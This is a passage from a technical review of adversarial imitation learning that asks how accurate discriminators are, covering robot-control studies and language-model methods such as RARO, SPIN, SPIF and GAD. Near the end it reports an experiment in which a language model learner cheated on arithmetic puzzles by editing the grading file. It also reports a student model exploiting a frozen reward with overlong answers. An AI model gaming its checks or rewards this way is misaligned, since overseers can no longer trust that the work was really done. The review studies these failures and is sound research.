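Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021), in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, varied more than 50 design choices at once and trained over 500,000 agents. Five of their ten tasks used walking or running robots, and the other five used a simulated hand that turns a pen, opens a door or hammers a nail. Programs supplied the demonstrations for eight tasks, and people supplied them for the other two, which were versions of the door and hammer tasks.

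Orsini and colleagues first trained over 120,000 agents with randomly chosen settings, removed the clearly bad options, and trained over 250,000 more. They scored each agent by its average return over the course of training, which favours agents that learn quickly. For each option, such as a particular regulariser, they reported the 95th percentile of the scores, which is about what a user could expect from the best of 13 random configurations. Varying all the settings together reveals interactions that changing one at a time would miss. However, choosing the best configuration requires the true reward, which someone who needs imitation learning usually lacks.

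Many of the settings that gave the best returns would move the discriminator's output away from the probability that a sample came from the expert rather than the current learner, at least when data are plentiful.

| Choice | What worked best | Likely effect on D |
|---|---|---|
| Replay buffer for the learner's samples | As large as possible | The target compares the expert with all past learners |
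| Learning rate, if nothing regularises the network itself | 0.000001, or 100 to 300 times below the learner's | D lags behind a changing learner |
| Weight decay, which shrinks the weights | A coefficient of 10, far above the usual values | Scores move towards 0 and outputs towards 1/2 |
| Gradient penalty | A target slope of 1, by a small margin on most tasks | D cannot settle at 1/2 everywhere |
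| Input | States and actions, though states alone did almost as well | With states alone, D cannot compare actions directly |

The most surprising result is that a much lower learning rate for the discriminator gave better returns, even though two-timescale training calls for a higher one. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the low rate acts as a regulariser, because it helped only when nothing else constrained the inside of the network.

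These results do not prove that an inaccurate D is better. The learner had 11 demonstrations per task, and Orsini and colleagues kept only every twentieth step, leaving about 550 pairs from 1,000-step episodes. A discriminator that minimised its training loss could memorise so few pairs. A slowly trained or heavily regularised one may be closer to D* on new samples, despite its bias. Measuring the loss on held-out demonstrations would help distinguish these explanations, but Orsini and colleagues ranked discriminators by the learner's return.

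Spectral normalisation, which limits how much each layer can stretch its input, was the best regulariser overall. Gradient penalties, weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, were only slightly worse. On the four easiest robots, the learner did very well without any regulariser. Earlier researchers had tested only one configuration of the other settings when they concluded that a learner that reuses old samples needs a gradient penalty. Rescaling the inputs often mattered more than the choice of reward or reinforcement learning algorithm, and could help or harm depending on the task.

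Building the learner's action probability into the discriminator, as AIRL does, reduced returns considerably. Orsini and colleagues attribute this mainly to poor results with soft actor-critic, which reuses old samples. These results were possibly poor because the probability came from the current policy, when it should come from the past policies that produced the samples, as Finn and colleagues noted.

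One result suggests that a sufficiently bad discriminator does harm the learner. Starting from a behavioural cloning policy gave little lasting benefit, because the learner's performance usually fell quickly at the beginning of training. Orsini and colleagues attribute this drop to updates based on a randomly initialised discriminator and critic (the network that predicts future reward). The experiment does not separate the effects of the two.

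### Human demonstrations

Human demonstrations changed several of the rankings. With an absorbing state, AIRL's reward was best on every task with program-generated demonstrations, while GAIL's was best with human ones. Learners imitating people also benefited from smaller discriminators, lower learning rates and more regularisation. Leaving actions out of the discriminator's input helped on average with human data but hurt on most of the other tasks.

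Orsini and colleagues point out that exact imitation may have been impossible on the tasks with human demonstrations. The demonstrators could stop when they thought the task was complete, but every learner's episode lasted exactly 200 steps. People also paused before acting, perhaps because they were thinking, and their next action could depend on more than the current state. If the learner cannot match the expert, D* does not reach 1/2 everywhere, even if training goes well.

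The choice of reward then affects the result of training as well as its speed. With an optimal discriminator and episodes of fixed length, training with GAIL's reward minimises the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is bounded, while training with AIRL's reward minimises a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which becomes infinite if the learner does anything that the expert never does. Orsini and colleagues suspect that the bounded penalty suits human data better because some mismatch is unavoidable. This explanation is reasonable, but it is based on only two tasks and assumes an optimal discriminator, and they did not test whether theirs was optimal.

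### Separating the ratio from the reward

Chirra and colleagues divided adversarial imitation into two stages. In the first, density ratio estimation, the discriminator produces a score z that estimates the log density ratio. In the second, reward assignment, a fixed function turns z into a reward. They left the first stage unchanged and searched for a better function for the second.

The search began with the four functions compared earlier (GAIL, log D, AIRL and FAIRL), written as short programs. Each generation then followed the same procedure.

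1. Choose 20 pairs of functions at random from the current population.
2. Give each pair and its performance scores to a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, and ask it for a new function that combines their strengths.
3. Train learners with each new function on a small version of the arcade game Space Invaders, using 16 random seeds.
4. Measure the Wasserstein distance between the learners' behaviour and the expert's, and keep the ten functions with the smallest distances.

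Ten generations produced 200 candidates in three hours. The best function was

r(z) = 0.5 · sigmoid(z) · (tanh(z) + 1).

Chirra and colleagues call the resulting method Discovered Adversarial Imitation Learning, or DAIL. Since 0.5(tanh(z) + 1) equals sigmoid(2z), the reward can be written as sigmoid(z) · sigmoid(2z). It always lies between 0 and 1 and falls quickly when z is negative. The table compares it with the other rewards for an equal mix of expert and learner samples.

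| Score z | D | DAIL | GAIL | AIRL | log D | FAIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.002 | 0.13 | −2 | −2.13 | 0.27 |
| −1 | 0.27 | 0.03 | 0.31 | −1 | −1.31 | 0.37 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0 | −0.69 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 1.31 | 1 | −0.31 | −2.72 |

On Space Invaders, DAIL's distance from the expert was 20% smaller than GAIL's, and its return was 12.5% higher. Chirra and colleagues then tested DAIL's function on two other arcade-style games and five simulated robots. DAIL clearly outperformed the four original rewards on the games. On the robots, its mean return was higher, but its median was slightly below AIRL's, and AIRL did better on Reacher. DAIL also beat GAIL on Space Invaders when the reinforcement learning algorithm was changed. A second search on Space Invaders produced functions with similar shapes. In a search on another game, Breakout, the five best functions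 included DAIL's multiplied by two.

The returns are further evidence that a learner can score well without imitating the expert exactly. DAIL scored 1.65 on Hopper, on a scale where random play scores 0 and the expert scores 1, so its learner cannot have reproduced the expert's behaviour there.

The clearest evidence that reward assignment matters comes from a comparison with other divergences. A reward based on the squared Hellinger distance scored between 0.82 and 1.49 on the five robots but about 0 on both games, although the discriminator's objective was the same in each case. This reward is negative wherever the learner does something more often than the expert. The robots' episodes had a fixed length, but the games could end early, so the learners may have ended them early to avoid negative rewards. Chirra and colleagues give that explanation only for AIRL and log D.

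### Does the new reward compensate for the discriminator?

Chirra and colleagues attribute DAIL's success to how little it rewards poor behaviour. During training on Space Invaders, many of the learner's scores lay between −1 and 0, with a tail reaching about −2, which they associate with nearly random play. GAIL's reward at z = −2 is 18% of its reward at z = 0, while DAIL's is less than 1%. They tested the two factors of DAIL's reward separately. The factor that gives more reward at z = −2 produced the worst results, and the full product produced the best, as their explanation predicts.

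But these scores are the discriminator's estimates, and Chirra and colleagues did not compare them with true log ratios. They trained the discriminator with a gradient penalty, which tends to shrink scores towards zero, so a score of −2 could correspond to a much lower true log ratio. The search also kept the discriminator's settings fixed. DAIL's steepness might therefore partly compensate for that discriminator's bias, instead of being the best response to a correct ratio.

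Further results on the games support this possibility. Chirra and colleagues repeated the comparison with five ways of regularising the discriminator and averaged the returns over three games, including Space Invaders.

| Reward | No regulariser | Weight decay | Entropy bonus | Spectral normalisation | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAIL | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| GAIL | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.32 | 0.73 |

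DAIL did better in three cases and GAIL in two. On the game Asterix, changing DAIL's regulariser from a gradient penalty to weight decay doubled its score from 0.66 to 1.33. The two stages are mathematically separate, but the best reward function depends on how the discriminator was trained.

### Same discriminator, different learner

Two methods with the same D* can still push the learner in opposite directions. Suppose the learner can choose between two two-step routes, where the correct scores are 2 and −2.5 on the first and 0 at both steps on the second. Without discounting, AIRL adds the scores, so the first route earns −0.5 and the second 0. GAIL gives 2.13 + 0.08 = 2.21 for the first and 1.39 for the second. AIRL therefore rewards the second route more and GAIL the first, although both have estimated the ratio correctly.

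A learner can also improve when the estimates are poor. If every score is a third of its correct value, so is every AIRL reward. In episodes of fixed length without an entropy term, this does not change which policy is best. In a task with a single decision, any estimate that ranks the actions correctly identifies the best one, as long as the reward increases with the score. In longer tasks, though, the learner adds up rewards across steps, so errors at different steps can change how the routes rank.

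Performance therefore does not establish whether D equals D*, because good or poor results could instead be due to the policy update, the reward function or the handling of episode endings.

### How recent papers treat the optimal discriminator

Researchers still assume an optimal discriminator when they justify new methods. Chirra and colleagues summarise an argument that the learner's occupancy measure converges to the expert's "under the assumption that the discriminator is optimized to its optimum" in every iteration. In their experiments, they trained the discriminator for one pass over the data per round, splitting the data into 8 batches for the games and 32 for the robots. They plotted its scores as log density ratios but did not test whether it had reached the optimum.

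Bourdrez, Vérine and Cappé (2026), in *Learning To Sample From Diffusion Models Via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, apply the same idea to image generation rather than control. Their learner adjusts how a generator gradually turns noise into a picture, and its expert data are real images with different amounts of added noise. They state the ratio D/(1 − D) "Assuming an optimal discriminator", but they also soften the discriminator's labels at high noise levels. This changes its optimal output there, so even perfect training would not give the stated ratio. Their experiments measure the quality and variety of the images. They could easily have checked the discriminator at the highest noise level, where the expert's and learner's samples are both almost pure noise, so D* should be close to 1/2.

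Some papers make claims about the discriminator's accuracy without assuming that it is optimal. In *Adversarial Dual On-Policy Distillation from Expressive Teacher*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) replace the usual classifier with a generative model that has one setting for the expert and another for the learner. The discriminator compares how well each setting reconstructs a state-action pair. They write that the discriminator's score becomes "a better-calibrated indicator of expert-likeness as training progresses". The main experiments, on six tasks with four random seeds each, measure success rates, returns and running time, but do not compare the discriminator's outputs with the true labels.

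One result from Wan and colleagues shows why that comparison matters. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged robot, their learner reached a return of only 99 from demonstrations with an average return of 265, while a cloning method reached 247. They suggest that the discriminator could not recover a meaningful density ratio from such poor demonstrations. But the ratio is as well defined for a poor expert as for a good one. The discriminator may have estimated it badly, or the learner may have failed to use a good estimate, and we can't tell which from the return.

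The discriminator's loss in the same paper also appears to contain a misprint. As printed, the discriminator minimises the expert's average of log(1 − D) plus the learner's average of log D. This sum has no minimum, since it falls without limit as D approaches 0 or 1. The paper's background section gives the standard objective, which does lead to D*.

*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* relies much less on the discriminator. Its learner first trains without one, by choosing actions that let a model of the environment reproduce the teacher's recorded transitions. Adversarial training follows for only 10 epochs, with a very low learning rate, because longer training could make the learner copy the teacher too rigidly or forget what it learned. The paper reports state-of-the-art results even without this stage, which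 raises the reward slightly and makes it more consistent. Most of the method's success is therefore not evidence that a discriminator converged.

### What an experiment would have to log

An experiment could answer the title question in an environment with a few hundred states, where a computer can calculate the expert's and learner's occupancy measures exactly. The discriminator and the learner should still be neural networks, trained in the usual way on a limited set of recordings. At regular intervals, the researchers would save both networks, the contents of the replay buffer, the mixing weight and any changes to the loss. For each saved learner, they would then obtain four scores for every state-action pair:

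- z, the score of the discriminator as it was during training;
- z_fit, the score after training that discriminator to completion on the same recordings and on samples from the saved learner;
- z_∞, the score after training it to completion on unlimited new samples from both policies;
- z*, the correct score, calculated from the occupancy measures and the mixing weight.

The total error then splits into three parts:

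z − z* = (z − z_fit) + (z_fit − z_∞) + (z_∞ − z*).

The difference z − z_fit comes from unfinished training and old samples in the buffer. The difference z_fit − z_∞ comes from limited data, and z_∞ − z* comes from the network's limits, any changes to the loss and optimisation failures. The researchers should report these errors separately for common and rare pairs.

Researchers would also need to record the distance between the two occupancy measures and the changes in both networks' weights, since D can track D* while the learner fails to approach the expert. When they cannot calculate a robot's occupancy measures, z* is unavailable, but they can still estimate the other scores by freezing the learner and collecting new samples from it and from a program-controlled expert.

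With these logs, the researchers could measure how accurate D is, but not whether its errors affect the learner. To find out, they could train a second group of learners in the small environment with rewards calculated from D*, recomputing D* after every policy step. They should do this with several reward functions, including GAIL's, AIRL's and DAIL's. If learners do no better with D* than with the trained discriminator, more accurate estimates would not help them under that reward. If DAIL's advantage disappears with D*, its reward was probably compensating for errors in the trained discriminator.

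## Discriminators in the training of language models

When the learner is a language model, the expert demonstrations are answers to prompts, written by people or by a stronger model. The discriminator takes each answer and its prompt as input.

### A whole answer as one action

Most of these methods treat the prompt as the state and the whole answer as a single action. *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) calls this a contextual bandit, a task with one decision and no later states. The expert and the learner answer the same prompts, so the visit frequencies cancel and D* depends only on how likely each is to give that answer to that prompt. Answers to separately drawn prompts are also independent samples, so the convergence proofs no longer need their mixing conditions.

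The number of possible answers makes it hard for a discriminator to learn the expert's probability. With 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) to choose from, there are 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible answers of 300 tokens. The expert has usually answered each prompt only once, so the discriminator has to generalise from other prompts. The expert's answers may also hardly overlap with the learner's. If the expert gives its own tokens a log probability that is on average 0.1 higher than the learner gives them, the Kullback–Leibler divergence over 300 tokens is 30 nats. In tests by Rhodes and colleagues, ordinary ratio estimation failed at about 20 nats.

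### Why a comparison needs no absolute probability

A discriminator can also compare two answers to the same prompt, one from each source. The usual loss for this, called Bradley–Terry, is −log sigmoid(s_E − s_L), where s_E and s_L are the scores of the expert's and the learner's answers. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove that the best score is

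s(x, y) = log(p_E(y|x) / p_L(y|x)) + c(x),

where c(x) can be any number that is the same for all answers to prompt x. They assume finitely many answers, each with a positive probability under both sources, and a score that can take any value for each answer.

To see why, take two answers i and j, and let d be the difference between their scores. The expert gives i and the learner j with probability p_E(i)p_L(j), and the reverse happens with probability p_E(j)p_L(i). Together these cases contribute

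p_E(i)p_L(j) · log(1 + e⁻ᵈ) + p_E(j)p_L(i) · log(1 + eᵈ)

to the loss. This is lowest when d is the logarithm of p_E(i)p_L(j) divided by p_E(j)p_L(i), which is the difference between the two log density ratios. Adding c(x) to every score leaves d unchanged.

Suppose the expert gives answer A 80% of the time and B 20% of the time, and the learner does the reverse. Scores of 1.39 for A and −1.39 for B are optimal, but so are 11.39 and 8.61, which add 10 to both. The sigmoid turns the original scores into the correct probabilities that the expert wrote each answer, 0.80 and 0.20, but turns the shifted ones into values above 0.999. Most of the studies below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which samples several answers to each prompt and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, so the learner's update is the same with either pair of scores. Both pairs also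 imply the same probability when A and B are shown in random order, one from each source. The chance that the expert wrote A is then sigmoid(2.77), or 0.94.

### A critic that reasons

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) introduces RARO, a method whose discriminator, called the critic, is a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. RARO was designed to teach a learner to reason when it has only expert answers to learn from and no program can check the result.

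In the initial design, the critic read one answer and received a reward of 1 for naming its source correctly. Even perfect training on this reward would not produce a probability. If D* is 0.6, a critic that outputs "expert" 60% of the time is right 52% of the time, while one that always outputs "expert" is right 60% of the time, so the reward favors always outputting "expert". The design was also unstable, because when the learner is good, the critic can only guess, which makes the learner's reward noisy.

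In the final version, the critic is given an expert answer and a learner answer to the same question, and either picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. On the mathematics task, the critic's reward is 1 for picking the expert's answer, 0.55 for a tie and 0 for picking the learner's. The learner's reward is 1 if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Given its rewards, the critic does best by picking an answer only when the probability that it is the expert's exceeds 0.55. This happens when the answer's density ratio is more than 1.22 times the other's, a comparison that doesn't require the exact value of either ratio.

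Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks with Qwen2.5 models of up to 7 billion parameters.

- **Countdown** asks for an expression that combines four given numbers to make 24. GPT-5 supplied the expert answers.
- **DeepMath** is a collection of about 103,000 mathematics problems with reference answers.
- **Poetry writing** uses about 40,000 published poems as expert answers to prompts that GPT-5 wrote for them. GPT-5 also judged the results.

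The RARO paper compares its method with supervised fine-tuning, which is behavioural cloning for text, and with four other methods. Rationalisation fine-tunes the model on expert answers and the model's own explanations of them. Iterative DPO repeatedly trains the model to prefer the expert's answer to its own. RL-Logit rewards reasoning that makes the expert's answer more probable under the model. The fourth method is reinforcement learning with a program that checks the answers. RARO does not use such a program.

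| Method | Countdown accuracy, 1.5 billion parameters | DeepMath accuracy, 7 billion | Poetry wins against the expert's poem, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Rationalisation | 12.5% | 48.6% | 5.1% |
| Iterative DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| RL-Logit | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
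| Reinforcement learning with a checker | 57.7% | 66.2% | not applicable |

On DeepMath, RARO's lead over the best method without a checker was smaller for smaller models, at 3.6 points with 1.5 billion parameters and 6.0 points with 3 billion. On Countdown, RARO's accuracy rose from 33.1% with 256 tokens for reasoning to 61.3% with 4,096, while supervised fine-tuning stayed at 40.7%.

Cai and colleagues also used the trained critic to choose among 16 of the learner's answers to each DeepMath problem in a knockout tournament, which raised the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 57.8% to 68.4%. The critic had therefore learned something about which answers are correct, as well as how to recognise the expert's.

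### What kept the critic stable

Cai and colleagues removed parts of RARO one at a time, using DeepMath and the smallest model. The full method reached 41.3%, compared with 35.7% for supervised fine-tuning.

Removing the replay buffer lowered accuracy the most, to 35.4%. Half of the critic's training pairs normally contain answers from earlier in training. Without them, the learner appeared to cycle through tricks that the critic no longer detected. The critic's reward began to oscillate severely after about 300 steps, and eventually the critic declared a tie every time. Preventing the critic from reasoning before its verdict also made it always declare a tie, and accuracy fell to 35.9%. Showing the critic single answers instead of pairs made the learner's reward much noisier and lowered accuracy to 36.9%. Removing the tie option lowered accuracy to 38.6%.

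RARO also uses the same network for the critic and the learner. Separate networks reached 39.4%, but the difference from the shared network's result is no larger than the standard deviation of either result, so it is weak evidence that sharing helps. RARO also discards overlong outputs and omits two of GRPO's usual normalisations.

These measures did not stabilise training on every task. With the largest model on poetry, both players' rewards and the validation score oscillated during training, although the score rose overall.

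### A discriminator made from two versions of the model

Self-play fine-tuning, which Zixiang Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024 as SPIN, needs no separate discriminator. Each round has three steps.

1. The current model, π_k, answers the prompts.
2. A new version, π, learns to separate the expert's answers from π_k's, using β · log(π(y|x)/π_k(y|x)) as the score in the pairwise loss.
3. The new version becomes the current model.

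In SPIN, the new version of the model is both the discriminator and the next learner. If a learner maximises a reward r minus β times its Kullback–Leibler divergence from π_k, its best policy is proportional to π_k · exp(r/β). Solving this for r gives SPIN's score plus a term that depends only on the prompt and cancels in the pairwise loss. Training the discriminator therefore also produces the learner's best response to it.

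If training minimises the loss exactly, the next model is proportional to π_k · (p_E/π_k)^(1/β). Suppose there are two possible answers and the expert gives the first 60% of the time, while the current model gives it 20% of the time. With β = 1, the next model gives it 60% of the time, and with β = 2, 38%. With β = 0.5, the next model overshoots to 90%, the one after that returns to 20%, and later models keep alternating between the two. Li and colleagues prove that for β of at least 1, each round multiplies the divergence from the expert by at most 1 − 1/β.

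Li and colleagues also read self-play as adversarial imitation, a game between a policy and a penalised reward like the one in Ho and Ermon's theorem. For a version with a linear loss, they prove that the duality gap shrinks in proportion to R²/√K, where K is the number of rounds and R is the largest possible reward. The duality gap measures how much the two players could gain by changing strategy. They acknowledge two limits: the proof assumes the true reward and the expert's policy are both realizable, and the result applies to the average of all the models, while users keep the last one.

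SPIN's reward has no bound, so R can be very large. Li and colleagues therefore propose a squared penalty on the reward and call the resulting method SPIF. The best reward for a fixed learner becomes

r*(x, y) = (1/c) · (p_E − π_k)/(p_E + π_k) = (2D* − 1)/c,

where c sets the strength of the penalty. This reward lies between −1/c and 1/c and is a linear function of the source probability. In practice, SPIF trains the score β · log(π/π_k) towards 1/c on expert answers and −1/c on the model's own, with an extra term that keeps π close to π_k.

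That score cannot always reach its target. Li and colleagues used β = 0.001 and c = 2, so a score of 0.5 requires a log ratio of 500. An answer's probability cannot exceed 1, so the log ratio is at most −log π_k. For a 256-token answer with an average log probability of −1 per token under π_k, the score can be at most 0.256. In such cases, the realizability assumption fails for the practical method.

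Li and colleagues trained three models for three rounds on 50,000 expert answers. The table shows their average scores on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. SPACE is another variant of self-play.

| Model | Before training | Supervised fine-tuning | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
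| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

In a longer run with Qwen3-4B, SPIF stopped improving after the third of six rounds. These tests do not measure how closely a model's answers resemble the expert's. The size of SPIN's gradients fell from about 10,000 to about 0.0001 during training, as one would expect if the model came to separate the two sets of answers almost perfectly. SPIF's gradients stayed between about 10 and 100.

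### Learning from a closed model

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. Many companies release only their model's text, without its token probabilities, so the student cannot match those probabilities directly. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses a pairwise discriminator to train the student from text alone. The method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), starts the discriminator as a copy of the student with an added output for the score. The student and discriminator first train on the teacher's answers for one pass over the data, then take turns updating for two more passes.

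The teacher was GPT-5-Chat, and GPT-4o graded the answers. On held-out prompts from the same source as the training data, a student with 14 billion parameters scored 50.0 before training, 50.6 after supervised fine-tuning and 52.1 after GAD. The teacher scored 51.7. But the GAD student's answers averaged 439 tokens, while the teacher's averaged 329, so the student had not learned to reproduce the teacher's answers exactly.

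Ye and colleagues also compared GAD with a frozen discriminator, which they trained for two passes on a fixed student's answers and then used as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was exploiting this reward with answers of up to 1,300 tokens. Under GAD, which keeps retraining the discriminator, the student remained stable for thousands of steps.

The frozen discriminator may have been wrong about long answers, which the original student seldom wrote. But even a perfect frozen discriminator can keep the student from matching the expert. If the reward is the log ratio of the expert's probability p_E to the original student's probability π₀, and training subtracts w times the divergence from π₀, the best policy is proportional to π₀ · (p_E/π₀)^(1/w). This equals p_E only when w = 1. Ye and colleagues used 0.001, although GRPO's rescaling of the rewards changes the effective value.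 With w this small, the student would almost always give the answers with the highest ratio. Retraining the discriminator prevents this by lowering the score of any answer that the student overuses.

Ye and colleagues found that replacing a 3-billion-parameter discriminator with a 7-billion-parameter one lowered the 3-billion-parameter student's score from 48.9 to 47.8, but they did not measure whether the larger discriminator was more accurate. Replacing the pairwise loss with the ordinary log loss lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.9.

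### Combining a discriminator with a checker

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, also retrain their discriminator continually, but the reward for an answer is the discriminator's output D if the answer passes an automatic checker and zero if it fails. On a bug-fixing task, this raised accuracy from 50% to 65% while keeping the edits about as small as human ones.

In another test, the learner could cheat on arithmetic puzzles by editing the file that graded them. When trained on the checker alone, it cheated in more than 96% of answers. With the discriminator, cheating rose briefly around step 30 and then fell to about 1%. Damani and colleagues suggest that once cheating became common, the discriminator learned to recognise it as typical of the learner.

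An exact discriminator would not have kept the learner's cheating rate at 1%, because 10% of the demonstrations contained cheating. If the learner's cheating looked like the cheating in the demonstrations, D* would be about 0.1/(0.1 + 0.01) = 0.91 for cheating and 0.48 for honest answers, so cheating would get a higher reward. Either the discriminator was inaccurate on these answers, or the learner cheated too rarely to discover this.

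The discriminator's input also affects stability. In a story-writing task, a discriminator that received full stories relied heavily on their length, and the length of the learner's stories oscillated widely. Training was steadier when the discriminator received short descriptions of plot, style and tone. Damani and colleagues say they reduced instability through engineering effort but did not eliminate it.

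### How accurate the discriminators were

Few of these studies measured the discriminator itself.

| Study | What it reports about the discriminator |
|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | Reward and share of ties during training; no calibration |
| Li and colleagues | Size of rewards and gradients; no accuracy or calibration |
| Ye and colleagues | No accuracy or calibration |
| Damani and colleagues | No accuracy or calibration in the main results |
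| Ma and colleagues | Accuracy on new pairs before each update; no calibration |

Ma and colleagues compared GAD with a version that draws half of each discriminator batch from the 4,096 most recent stored comparisons. In one run of 748 updates, GAD's discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's in an average of 89.4% of new pairs, compared with 90.3% for the version with stored comparisons. If the student matched the teacher, a perfect discriminator would score the teacher's answer higher in 50% of pairs. An average of 89.4% requires the R-distance over all reward functions to average at least 1.08, out of a maximum of 2, so the student was still far from the teacher for much of the run.

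GAD's accuracy also fell below 50% six times, once to 41.4%. A perfect discriminator would do worse than chance only through sampling noise, so these dips suggest that the discriminator sometimes fell well behind the student. With stored comparisons, accuracy fell below 50% once, to 46.1%.

Stored comparisons change the target, as replay buffers do in control tasks. In the example with answers A and B, if the stored answers are half A and half B, the correct score difference falls from 2.77 to 2.01. Students trained with stored comparisons nevertheless did better, by 1.0 to 2.0 points on average depending on the student and the judge. Ma and colleagues prove that replay makes the reward more accurate if it reduces variance by more than it increases squared bias, but they did not measure either.

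RARO's learner improved even though its critic appears to have made many mistakes, judging roughly by its ties. After about 150 steps, the critic rated around 70% of pairs as ties. The smallest model solved only 41% of the DeepMath test problems. If the model's accuracy in training was similar, many ties must have paired a wrong answer with a correct one, which a perfect critic would have told apart.

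A discriminator can be accurate without providing a useful reward. In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Leqi and Nagpal (2026) trained simple discriminators on eight features, including length and ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. On held-out prompts, a random expert answer outscored a random learner answer 83% of the time for answers aimed at adults and 91% for answers aimed at children. But when they used the scores to choose the best of 16 learner answers, a judge preferred the chosen answer to a random one in only 54% of decided cases for adults and 63% for children. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 answers were too alike for selection to help much. The discriminators had also learned to separate the expert from the learner rather than to rank the learner's own answers.
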